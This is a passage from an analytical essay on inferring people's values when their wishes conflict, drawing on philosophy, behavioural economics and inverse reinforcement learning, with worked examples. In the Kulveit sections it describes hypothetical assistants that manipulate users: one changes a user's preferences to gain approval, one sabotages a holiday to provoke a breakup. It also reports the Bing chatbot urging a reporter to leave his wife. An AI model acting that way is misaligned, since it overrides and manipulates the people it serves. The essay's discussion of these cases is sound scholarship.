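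Not every change of mood is a distortion. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites evidence that hunger and arousal change how impatient people are and how they weigh risks, and that scarcity pushes them toward immediate relief. It adds that some researchers see some of these shifts as sensible responses to limited attention. If a woman can't pay rent that is due today, she may be right to say that she wants a loan now and will think about the interest later.

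### Whether willpower runs out

The theory of ego depletion, which psychologists introduced in 1998, claims that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. This seems to justify an assistant in discounting whatever people say at the end of a demanding day.

Several teams have tested the theory in many laboratories at once. The first large attempt, which Discover reported, used computer tasks from a recent paper because the original tasks were too elaborate. *A multilab replication of the ego depletion effect* tried a different pair of computer tasks. Defenders objected that the first attempt had used methods uncommon in depletion research, so Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, asked experts to propose typical ones. In one version, participants crossed out the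 letter "e" in a text under easy or demanding rules, and researchers then timed how long they persisted with unsolvable puzzles. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, suspected that the earlier tasks had been too mild, so they had participants spend 30 to 40 minutes on a task that requires looking away from something that suddenly appears.

| Study | Laboratories or samples | Participants | Effect (d) |
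|---|---|---|---|
| First large replication, reported in Discover | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| *A multilab replication of the ego depletion effect* | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 |
| Dang and colleagues | 14 | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 |

With an effect of 0.06, the average participant who had just exercised self-control would do worse than about 52% of those who had not. With the effect in the last row, the figure would be 62% to 64%. Vohs and colleagues' result was not statistically significant. They excluded 30% of participants under rules they had set in advance. When they included everyone, the effect was 0.08, which was significant but still tiny.

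*Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review that defends the theory, says that its replicability "has now been well established". That claim was too strong at the time, because the earlier large studies had found little or no effect. The 2025 result makes it plausible that a long and demanding effort has a modest effect, but Dang and colleagues measured that effect with another short laboratory task, which is very different from deciding whether to go to bed. An assistant has no good reason to assume that Ana's willpower has run out by midnight. Whether she is short of sleep is a separate question, which the assistant can ask her.

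### A quarrel and an unopened test result

Tom tells his assistant that he wants to be fair to his sister, who shares the care of their father with him. On Sunday she shouted at him for not doing enough. Tom says he does half the hospital trips, and he asks for help with a message telling her she owes him an apology. He doesn't mention that he cancelled the last two. He believes what he says, because when he thought about who does what, the trips he had made came to mind easily and he had already dismissed the cancellations as exceptions.

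An assistant that understood Tom perfectly would learn that he values fairness and believes he does half the work. It would write a message that would be fair if that were true. Understanding him better wouldn't help, because the mistake is in what he believes, and a chatbot that flattered him would only make him more sure of it. Encouraging him to act on his values would make things worse, because he would send the message sooner.

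Tom needs a check on the facts. The assistant could ask what his sister would say happened, and which of her complaints he would find hardest to answer. A similar exercise worked in the lawsuit experiment, but the students had all 27 pages in front of them, while Tom would have to search his memory, which is how he went wrong in the first place. The family calendar or his sister would be a better source. Explaining motivated reasoning to him probably won't help much, because the participants who heard about the bias attributed it to their opponents, and he may well attribute it to his sister. The check could also support Tom's complaint, if it shows that she did cancel four trips.

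Two weeks ago Ruth had a biopsy, and she told her doctor that she would read the result as soon as it arrived and then ring to discuss it. She meant it, because she thinks patients should be honest with their doctors. The result came on Tuesday. It is now Friday, and the doctor has left a message asking whether she has seen it, but she can't bear to open the result or ring back. She tells her assistant all of this.

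Ruth's account needs no correction. She underestimated her fear at the clinic, much as the smokers underestimated their craving, but she knows about it now. Her case looks like akrasia, except that she doubts whether she is able to open the result. Even if the assistant confirmed every detail of her story and understood exactly how she feels, she would still not have opened it.

She needs support to act. A friend could sit with her while she reads it, or she could ask the doctor to tell her by phone. She can also be honest with the doctor without opening anything, and the assistant could help her write two lines saying that she hasn't looked because she is afraid. If she had expected the fear, she could have asked the clinic to ring her instead. The assistant shouldn't promise that she will feel better than she expects, because the tenure study concerned a professional disappointment and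 is weak evidence of how she would feel after a cancer diagnosis.

### The first premise again

The first premise of the argument for stated values was that what a person says, chooses or approves reveals her values. Tom says he wants to be fair and Ruth says she wants to be honest, and both are right. But Tom's request also reflects a false belief about hospital trips, and he would rate the finished message highly. Ruth's behaviour since Tuesday suggests that she would rather keep information from her doctor. If their assistants relied on his approval or her choices, they would misjudge what Tom and Ruth value.

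General statements of value are safer than requests, but they can also change. Kunda cites evidence that people endorse different attitudes, and describe themselves differently, on different occasions. Asking more carefully doesn't fully solve this, because the question can change the answer. Kanwal and Tran point to experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate, although the probabilities were the same. In others, people's stated preferences depended on whether they chose between options, rated them or priced them. If one assistant asks Ruth whether she wants to know the result and another asks whether she wants to stop worrying about it, she may sincerely give them different answers.

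The premise is therefore defensible only in a weaker form, that a person's words are evidence of varying quality about her values. They are worse evidence when she stands to gain from her answer, or when she is predicting how she will feel in a state she is not in. An assistant can't avoid the problem by always preferring what she said when she was calm. In the clinic, Ruth was right about what mattered to her but wrong about what she would be able to do. Tom may have been calm when he asked for his message, and the assistant could not have learned from his account about the two trips he cancelled.

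## Which of a person's conflicting wishes a system should follow

At breakfast Ana wants to be asleep by eleven, but at midnight she wants to keep talking. Her wishes conflict, although the second premise of the argument for stated values was that a person's values are consistent. An assistant that tries to do what she wants has to favour one wish over the other, and as Ruth's promise in the clinic showed, it can't simply trust the calmer one.

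### Whether a person is aligned with herself

Kulveit's argument in *The self-unalignment problem* depends on whether alignment is reflexive, that is, whether a person counts as aligned with herself by the standard we apply to a system. Suppose an assistant is aligned with Ana if it reliably promotes the goals she states. Ana says she wants to finish her thesis but spends the evening watching videos, so by that standard she is not aligned with herself.

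Kulveit thinks people fail the test under most definitions of alignment, or that the definitions are too vague for anyone to tell. He thinks researchers assume that the problem can wait, not that people are consistent. They expect to work out how to align a system with anything, then apply the method to messy people or leave that to a smarter AI. He replies that assistants already serve people who are in conflict with themselves. Each assistant therefore handles the conflict somehow, even if nobody chose how.

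He illustrates the methods with a toy model of a person. The model has several parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a procedure that turns the parts' goals into action. Some parts, but not necessarily all, may behave like small agents. Ana might have one part aimed at the thesis, one at rest and one at company, with a procedure that gives company far more weight at midnight than at breakfast. "What Ana wants" could then mean what her procedure produces, what the parts aim for, or what a better procedure would produce. The better procedure's outcome would be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no part could get more without another getting less.

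Assuming that the parts of a person share one picture of the world is a simplification. Tom's wish to be in the right affected which hospital trips he remembered, so a real person's parts may differ on the facts as well as the goals.

### Output, parts or the whole person

An assistant can take the output of Ana's procedure as its target, which is roughly what obeying instructions means. But a procedure for combining wishes can serve some of them badly, as a vote can, and the assistant will then neglect the same wishes. Kulveit imagines someone who asks for help being more productive at work but also gives attention to friends, family, sport and art. She would probably have more attention for work, at least for a while, if she stopped caring about these other things, so the assistant tries to make her stop. It may fully understand that she doesn't really want this, but its target is what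 she asked for. Kulveit adds that a system that learns how the parts of a person produce her decisions may also learn to change those parts so that she approves of more of what it does.

The request to be "more productive" came with obvious unspoken limits, and a decent assistant would respect them. But to find those limits, it has to consider wishes that the request left out.

Some proposals deliberately serve the parts directly. They replace the person's own procedure for deciding with a better one, such as fairer bargaining or much longer deliberation, or they look for changes that help one part without harming the others. This can be attractive, since Ana might get the company she wants without losing any sleep if she had supper with a friend. In Kulveit's counterexample, someone asks an assistant to find a nice place for a holiday with her partner. The assistant simulates years of her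 inner dialogue and concludes that she stays with him only because she is afraid of living alone, and that on reflection she would leave. It therefore books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. Even if the assistant's conclusions are right, she hasn't decided to leave him, and the assistant has replaced her way of deciding with its own.

It is also unclear how the parts should bargain. Kulveit discusses a theorem by Andrew Critch about a machine that serves two parties with different beliefs. If the machine's policy is Pareto-optimal by the parties' own expectations, it must increasingly favour the one who better predicts what the machine observes, so the parties have in effect bet influence on their forecasts. Suppose the part of Ana that wants company puts the chance of a bad morning after a late night at 0.4, and the part that wants rest puts it at 0.8. If they start with equal weight,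 each bad morning multiplies a part's weight by the probability it had given. The weights are 1 to 2 after one bad morning and 1 to 8 after three. Kulveit finds this somewhat cruel, because a wish can lose its influence through poor forecasting. Misjudging how tired she would be does not reduce Ana's need for company.

Developers might instead train a large model to represent the parts, the picture of the world and the procedure together. Kulveit thinks language models already do something similar. But a model of how Ana works doesn't settle what the system should do for her. He assumes that the usual next step would be to give every component more computing power, and he worries that the components would not grow in proportion. Whatever Ana gets from a long talk is harder to represent than hours of sleep, which are easy to count, so the model might give it less weight. The result would then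 depend more on the training process than on what she originally wanted. Kulveit gives no example of this happening, which makes the worry hard to assess.

Kulveit gives an example of how much it can matter which wishes a system follows. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The reporter presumably wanted both to stay married and to get a shocking story, and he got the story without leaving his wife. Kulveit uses the case to argue that someone can describe almost any behaviour as aligned if nobody has said which of the person's wishes count. He doesn't claim that the chatbot understood any of this.

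That conclusion is sound, though Kulveit offers no solution. He thinks coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, addresses the right problem but is far too vague to build.

### Letting the reflective self decide

People have conflicting wishes, but they also have preferences about which ones to act on. Ana wants the videos but wishes she didn't, so perhaps the assistant should follow the second wish.

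Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) is the classic philosophical account of how a person sides with one of her conflicting desires. Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or not to have some desire a second-order desire. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but has no wish to take the drug. Frankfurt therefore defines a narrower kind of second-order desire, the second-order volition, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

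He illustrates it with three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible:

- The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants the second desire to win. When he takes the drug, he can say that a force other than his own moved him.
- The addict whom Frankfurt calls a wanton may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which of them wins.
- The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded.

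An assistant that saw only what the three men took would record the same revealed preference for each. Frankfurt's account gives it a reason to treat them differently. The account also gives the assistant a reason to stop talking to Ana if she says at midnight that she wishes she wanted to go to bed.

Frankfurt, however, was writing about free will and what makes someone a person. He didn't argue that second-order volitions are wise. He says in a footnote that people can form them capriciously, without serious thought, and that they need no particular basis. The claim that others should serve the desire a person sides with therefore needs its own defence.

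In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) objects that Frankfurt's account doesn't explain what it is to take sides among one's desires. If Ana wants her desire for sleep to win, that is one more desire, and she may also wish she were less strict with herself. Watson argues that higher-order desires only add competitors to the conflict, because a person could be as indifferent about which second-order desire wins as the wanton is about his cravings. Appealing to third-order desires raises the same question.

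Frankfurt anticipated this objection and argued that a person can commit herself so decisively to a desire that the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no further question to ask. Watson thinks this is arbitrary if it only means that she refuses to go on to still higher orders. If the commitment itself is what matters, the orders of desire are unnecessary, since she can commit herself directly to going to bed.

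Kulveit makes a similar point about machines. If a system considers a person's preferences about her own preferences, the conflict can reappear at that level, because she may have several stable combinations of the two. Ana could become a strict student who sees few friends and is content to be like that, or someone who hands in her thesis in September, has a good summer, and is also content. Either Ana would endorse being the way she is, so the assistant can't use endorsement to decide which one to help her become.

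Watson proposes distinguishing what a person values from what she merely desires. For example, a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see nothing good in doing so. According to Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends she would say make for a good and defensible life if she were speaking in a cool moment and not deceiving herself. This distinction is more useful to an assistant than counting orders of desire, because it shows why some desires deserve no weight and because the assistant can ask Ana for her reasons. It also depends heavily on what a person would say in a cool moment.

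### Huckleberry Finn

Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884) contains the best-known case against trusting what a person decides on calm reflection. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck was taught that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner, and he believes it. He decides that he ought to turn Jim in, but when he gets the chance he can't do it, and he thinks this is weakness. Later he decides to help Jim whatever the consequences for himself. Even then, according to an essay in the literary journal VQR, he is still convinced that slavery is right and that he is in the wrong. He resolves to "steal" Jim and never speaks of freeing him.

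Huck's case is an example of what philosophers call inverse akrasia, in which a person acts against his best judgement and the act is better than the judgement. Jonathan Bennett read the story as a conflict between Huck's sympathy and a bad morality. Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. She thinks he has come to see Jim as a fellow human being and is responding to a good moral reason, though he couldn't state it.

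Frankfurt's account gives an uncomfortable result for Huck, who sides with his wish to do what he believes is right against his reluctance to betray Jim. Huck structurally resembles the unwilling addict, with compassion in place of the craving. Frankfurt recognized such cases, mentioning people who are moved by kindness when they intend to be nasty. He can consistently say that Huck's will is not free. But an assistant that followed the desire Huck sides with would help him write to Jim's owner.

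Watson comes closer to an answer. He says that wanting something only because of one's upbringing is not the same as valuing it. His example is a man who was raised to think divorce is always wrong and still shrinks from it, although he can see no justification for staying married. An assistant could discount that aversion because the man himself rejects it. Huck's case is harder because he accepts what he was taught. If someone asked him when he was calm what a decent person would do, he would say "turn Jim in". Watson's test relies on Huck's judgement, which his upbringing also shaped.

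In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) argues that a careful reading of the novel, especially its final part, doesn't support the lessons that Bennett and Arpaly draw from it. In that part, Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's elaborate and needless scheme for rescuing Jim, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Huck has fully grasped Jim's humanity. This weakens Arpaly's portrait of Huck more than it weakens the argument about reflective judgement, which requires only that a decent boy with a bad moral education could act as Huck does in the earlier chapters.

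Huck's case also mixes the question of what is better for Jim with the question of what is better for Huck. His lapse is better for Jim, but that doesn't mean it is better for Huck or expresses more of what he cares about. An everyday case with no victim separates the two questions.

### Owen's Thursdays

Owen works at a law firm and tells his AI assistant that he wants to become a partner. He asks it to help him keep Thursday evenings free for extra work. Most Thursdays he coaches a girls' football team instead, which he calls his procrastination problem. When the assistant asks why partnership matters to him, he repeats his father's reasons almost word for word and adds that everyone he trained with is trying for it. He has never missed a match, and on Friday mornings he is cheerful and talks about the team.

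If the assistant backs Owen's reflective wish, it will help him give up the coaching. That would repeat the mistake of Kulveit's productivity assistant, except that Owen would approve of each step. He wouldn't feel he had lost an argument, because he agrees that the coaching is a weakness. The pattern of his lapses suggests otherwise. He prepares for the same activity every week, keeps his promises to the people involved, and is glad about it afterwards, unlike Ana, who drifts to her videos because they are nearest.

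This isn't proof, because Owen may be avoiding hard work that he would be proud to have done, and coaching may be the most respectable way to avoid it. An ambition that came from a parent can also be real. Most people get their love of music or their honesty from somebody else, and those values are still theirs. The ideal's origin is a reason for an assistant to ask Owen more questions, such as what he would do about partnership if his father and his friends never heard of it, and whether he would miss the team.

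### The consistent chooser beneath the mistakes

Economists have had a similar argument about welfare. Traditional economics judges policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, assuming that those preferences don't change with irrelevant circumstances. But experiments show that people's choices often change with such circumstances. In one that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler reported in 1990, students who had been given a coffee mug asked a median price of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. In another, by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Whatever the delivery time, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier.

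A common response is to treat such inconsistencies as errors and to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", describe the ideal as a decision made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this response assumes a peculiar picture of a human being, in which a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences sits inside a psychological shell that distorts its information and interferes with its decisions. The economist then has to work out what the agent inside prefers. But nobody has offered a psychological account of this agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden doubt that it could be the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists often contrast with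 fast, automatic thinking. Slow thinking evolved later and mostly helps when fast thinking runs into trouble, so they see no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences on its own.

Their main argument concerns Joe, an ordinary man who takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's feelings but with perfect knowledge, reasoning and self-control, and ask whether the position of the food would still affect the SuperReasoner's choice.

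1. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him.
2. If those facts settled which was better, he would see it and choose accordingly.
3. Nothing guarantees that they do settle it. No known method turns pleasure and health into a single correct ranking.
4. If they don't, he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it.

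So perfect reasoning might leave Joe's choices as inconsistent as before. Some choices are still mistakes. Infante and his co-authors accept that a household makes one when it pays more than it needs to for identical electricity, because everyone agrees that a lower price for the same thing is better. There is no such common scale for comparing cake with fruit, or Ana's sleep with her conversation.

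People can impose consistency on themselves, and the statistician Leonard Savage did so in public. A puzzle devised by Maurice Allais offers a choice between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. It also offers a choice between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Many people take the certain sum in the first case and the larger prize in the second. If u stands for how much a person values each prize and the value of nothing is zero, the standard theory of rational choice draws these conclusions:

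- From the certain sum: u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2.5m) + 0.89 × u($500,000), so 0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2.5m).
- From the larger prize: 0.10 × u($2.5m) > 0.11 × u($500,000).

They can't both be true. Savage, who believed in the theory, had made the same pair of choices. He redescribed the gambles as numbered lottery tickets, found that he then preferred the $500,000, and reversed his second choice as an error. Infante and his co-authors see nothing wrong with the reversal, but they deny that he had discovered a preference he already had. He had looked at the problem in a third way and trusted that view more than the other two. Someone else could think just as carefully and revise the first choice instead.

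Reflection may work like this for Ana as well. If she thinks it over on Sunday and decides how much talk is worth an hour's sleep, she may be settling the question for the first time. Her decision deserves respect because she made it, and the assistant doesn't need to assume that a truer Ana held that view all along.

### Discarding only the choices that went wrong

The best reply is to stop searching for hidden preferences. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) define welfare directly in terms of choices. They separate the options a person chooses between from the conditions under which she chooses, such as the time of day or which option is labelled the default. By their criterion, one option is better for her than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. If she chooses the first under some conditions and the second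 under others, the criterion does not rank them.

Suppose Ana can stop talking at midnight, talk for ten more minutes, or talk until three. At breakfast she would rank them in that order. At midnight she would put ten more minutes first, talking until three second, and stopping at once last. She never chooses to talk until three when she could talk for ten more minutes, so by the criterion, ten more minutes is better for her. The criterion doesn't rank stopping at once against either of the others, because her preference depends on when she is asked. An assistant that knew all this would have a good reason to offer ten more minutes, without having to decide which ranking reflects what she really wants. But it would seldom know this much, because it sees only a few of the choices she might make.

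Bernheim and Rangel also allow an analyst to discard some choices before applying the rule. As Infante and colleagues describe it, a choice is suspect if the conditions in which the person made it impaired her ability to attend to information, process it, or do what she wanted. If Ana's laptop clock is two hours slow and she thinks it is ten in the evening, her choice to keep talking is little evidence of what she wants at midnight. The assistant can discard that choice, tell her the time, and ask again.

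The last kind of impairment is the troublesome one, because saying that Ana failed to carry out what she wanted at midnight assumes that she wanted to sleep, which is the point in dispute. Bernheim and Rangel describe the same disagreement about plans that reverse. Some people would trust the earlier choice because the person made it away from temptation. Others would trust the later one because she appreciates a reward properly only when it is in front of her and over-intellectualises it from a distance. They write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". When Ana plans on Monday to revise her chapter and does not do so on Tuesday, the criterion does not determine which wish to follow unless something identifiable went wrong on one of the two days.

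Infante and his co-authors regard the criterion as related to the approach they attack, since it ranks options only where the remaining choices agree. Thoma (2020) defends it in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*. She first adds a dilemma to the case against hidden preferences. If these preferences are real states of mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her better judgement, and people who give the usual answers to Allais's puzzle plainly aren't doing that. If they are only what a person would want under ideal conditions, they may have nothing to do with what she wants now. Thoma imagines that if she had all publicly available information, she would no longer want to read or learn anything, and points out that this is no guide to whether she should have books today.

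Bernheim and Rangel's criterion avoids the dilemma because it can leave some options unranked. Thoma would discard only clear mistakes, and she defines a mistake by the person's own standards. She draws on the distinction between judgements about ends and judgements about means in Bernheim's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016). If Ana keeps talking because she believes it will help her write tomorrow, that is a judgement about means, and what happened on past mornings may show that it is wrong. If she keeps talking because she enjoys it, she may not be making a mistake.

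*The Econ within or the Econ above* instead treats consistency as a standard that a person's preferences ought to meet. This answers the complaint about psychology, because it doesn't require claiming that there is a consistent reasoner inside her. However, the strict Ana and the relaxed Ana would meet a demand for consistency alone equally well.

The economists have not settled the matter. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Robert Sugden's criticisms, while Sugden, replying to a symposium on his book *The Community of Advantage*, stands by the charge about inner agents. Thoma's version of the criterion seems the most defensible of these positions for an assistant, although it often gives no answer when a person most wants help.

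### What favours the reflective wish

Where the criterion doesn't settle which wish to follow, an assistant can still look for evidence about the particular case. The clearest evidence for the reflective wish is that the competing choice rests on a mistake, such as a wrong clock or a false belief about tomorrow. It also helps to know whether the person still holds the reflective wish during the lapse. If Ana says at midnight, as she does at breakfast, that she ought to be in bed, the assistant has much better grounds for backing sleep than if she held that view only at breakfast. If she privately pays for a restriction on herself, that is also evidence for backing sleep.

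Ana's reasons also matter. She can say what the thesis is for, and she would still want to write it if her parents lost interest. If she felt relieved whenever something kept her from writing in the evening, or if, like Emily, she grew sadder each month she continued, that would count against the plan.

Regret is weaker evidence of what a person values than it seems. People usually regret the lapses they would be better off without, but they also feel guilty about breaking rules they absorbed as children, as Huck Finn did when he helped Jim escape slavery. Watson notes that such guilt can persist after a person stops believing in the rule. Owen may feel guilty at six on Thursday and happy by eight, so an assistant that asks him only at six will get a misleading answer.

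Whether the reflective wish should win by default, unless there is evidence against it, depends partly on how often people's lapses are better than their resolutions, which nobody seems to have measured. Cases like Huck's may be rare, and Ana's videos are probably a more typical lapse than Owen's football. But an assistant that works through conversation would tend to underestimate how often such cases occur. People tell it their resolutions, while the things they care about but haven't put into words show in where they go and whom they keep promises to, and much of that never reaches the assistant. Owen asked for help with his Thursdays and mentioned the coaching only as an obstacle. Unless the assistant asks what he does there, it will have plenty of information about why he wants to be a partner and almost none about the team.

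## Inferring values from behaviour that goes against them

Researchers have long worked on inferring people's goals from their actions, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). For example, a system that tracked where someone went on Thursdays could learn about his football team within weeks. IRL has trouble when people act against their own goals, because the same action can come from what a person wants, weakness of will or a mistake.

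### From actions to goals

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores what happens, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. IRL works backwards:

1. Record what a person does in various situations.
2. Assume a rule that connects what she wants with what she does.
3. For each candidate reward function, use the rule to predict what she would have done if that were what she wanted.
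4. Give each candidate a probability according to how well its predictions match the record.

The usual rule in step 2 is that people mostly choose the better option but make random mistakes, with large mistakes rarer than small ones. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(αQ), where Q is the reward the person can expect from it and α is how reliably she picks the better option. With two options and α = 1, this is the formula that RLHF commonly uses to model raters' choices. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes IRL and RLHF as closely related, except that IRL learns from demonstrations and RLHF from preferences between answers.

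Suppose Ana talked past midnight on 20 of the last 30 nights. Her odds of chatting were 2 to 1. With α = 1, the method infers that the chat is worth about 0.7 more to her than sleep, because e^0.7 is roughly 2. If she chats on 200 of 300 nights, the estimate stays the same but becomes more certain. The method treats the nights when she went to bed on time as the mistakes. It allows for random errors but not for errors that mostly go one way, so it counts a regular lapse as a preference.

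### Lunch at the doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values. They therefore changed the rule in step 2 so that simulated people can have false beliefs and weight a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), which makes their plans reverse much as present bias does. The program assigns a probability to each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, strength of discounting, randomness and whether the person foresees her own reversals.

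One program that infers people's preferences from their behaviour was tested on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to the nearer branch. The program infers that either she acts very randomly or she didn't foresee the temptation. If she didn't foresee it, she must prefer the café, but not by enough to walk past the doughnuts.

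Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop, perhaps because she knows she would give in to temptation if she passed it. But if the noodle shop on her route is closed, she may instead have set out for noodles without knowing that, and settled for the café.

In one case, a person ate doughnuts at two lunches and took the long way to the café for the third lunch. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version that did not allow for time-inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

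Evans and his co-authors compared the program with human judges, because nobody can check what an imaginary walker wants. In one experiment, 120 people who had seen the walker choose the café twice rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of her odd route. In another, 71 people without that background wrote their own explanations. These matched the program's on the three leading kinds, although false beliefs and plain preferences came ahead of temptation. In a third, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café.

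That last figure has a reported margin of 7 points, so the range includes an even split. It shows that people don't simply count choices, but it doesn't show that most of them side with the café. Agreeing with human judges also isn't the same as being right about what someone wants, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

The program could detect temptation because its designers had included it among the possible explanations. A more ambitious system would work out both what a person wants and how she goes wrong without that help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible.

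They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her good sense and all her biases. Suppose a system already knows what Ana would do in every possible situation. It still has to divide that behaviour into a planner and a reward, and many divisions fit perfectly:

- Ana wants sleep and plans sensibly, except that immediate pleasures attract her too strongly.
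- Ana plans perfectly and wants exactly what she does. She gets a reward of 1 for each thing she would do and 0 for anything else, so she wants to resolve on sleep at breakfast and to break the resolution at midnight.
- Ana hates exactly what she does and always chooses the worst option.
- Ana wants nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

Reversing both the reward and the planner in the sensible account leaves Ana's behaviour unchanged. In the reversed account, she wants to be exhausted and her planner works against whatever she wants.

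The proof is short. For any reward function, some planner produces Ana's behaviour regardless of it. More observation can't help, because the accounts all predict the same behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, points out that two scientific theories with identical predictions are equally useful for predicting. Two accounts of Ana's wants are not equally useful to an assistant, because it should help her to bed if one is right and keep her up if the other is. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever the system does, its shortfall under some compatible reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

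Scientists usually handle such problems by preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account. Every account must reproduce Ana's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The absurd accounts add only a line or two, such as "reward whatever she does", while a sensible account must specify how large each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include that difference.

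Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any reasonable programming language, the absurd accounts are among the shortest and the mirror image is about as short as the original. They only conjecture that the sensible account is longer. Their evidence is that human biases are complex, people differ in what they judge to be rational, and no one has yet found a simple rule for separating wants from errors. Even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to tell whether Ana wants sleep or exhaustion.

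People nevertheless infer one another's motives all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which they didn't get from observation. In one of their examples, a poker player with a strong hand matches the bet of a very confident opponent. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may be attracted to him, have judged from his manner that he holds the better hand, and want to flatter him by losing. Watching her play when she knows his cards would show which motive she has, provided she is trying to get what she wants.

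### What a known bias still leaves open

If a system knew exactly how a person discounts the future, it could rule out most of the absurd accounts of what she wants. But Skalse and Abate (2025) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that her behaviour can still fit more than one account.

One example is Maya's decision about whether to buy a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step after that are worth 30. She weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t).

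- When she decides whether to buy, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1, so she buys.
- At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

She does this if she is naive about her own reversals. If she foresaw the second step, she wouldn't buy. Skalse and Abate also consider a resolute person, who keeps to her original plan and exercises.

Lena enjoys buying memberships (+1), slightly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from it. She discounts as Maya does, and her figures at each decision are the same as Maya's, +1 for buying and −1 for exercising. The two women will therefore behave identically, including in how often they make random mistakes. But without the discounting, Maya should exercise, since −16 + 30 = +14, and Lena should not.

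Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If a person does not discount at a constant rate, there is always some environment in which a reward function other than their own would produce the same behaviour, but a different course of action would be best under it once the bias is gone. This happens in nearly every environment if the weight the person gives to the next step, relative to the present one, differs from the weight a system would use on their behalf. The proof covers naive, sophisticated and resolute people. It assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps. It also assumes that the system has unlimited data and a correct model of the person's discounting, so more data or a better model of discounting would not remove the ambiguity.

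The proof holds the environment fixed, but offering a new kind of choice can help reveal the women's values. Suppose a friend gives both women a membership and asks them today whether to book a class for tomorrow that they can't cancel. The class is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = +2 to Maya, so she books it, while Lena declines because it is worth −1/2 to her.

### Three readings of Ana's midnights

Ana's late chats have at least three plausible explanations. Suppose a chat is worth 6 to her at midnight, and she weighs that against how tired she will be the next day.

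- She values the chat. Tiredness will cost her 4 and she knows it, so staying up is worth 6 − 4 = +2.
- She values sleep but has present bias. Tiredness will cost her 10, which she counts at half, so staying up looks worth 6 − 5 = +1.
- She is mistaken about tomorrow. Tiredness will cost her 10, but she expects to wake rested and puts the cost at 4, so staying up looks worth +2.

She is still talking at midnight in each case, so a method that assumes she is rational and well informed will always infer that she values the chat. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) argues more generally that someone's behaviour may not reveal how she thinks the world works or what she wants.

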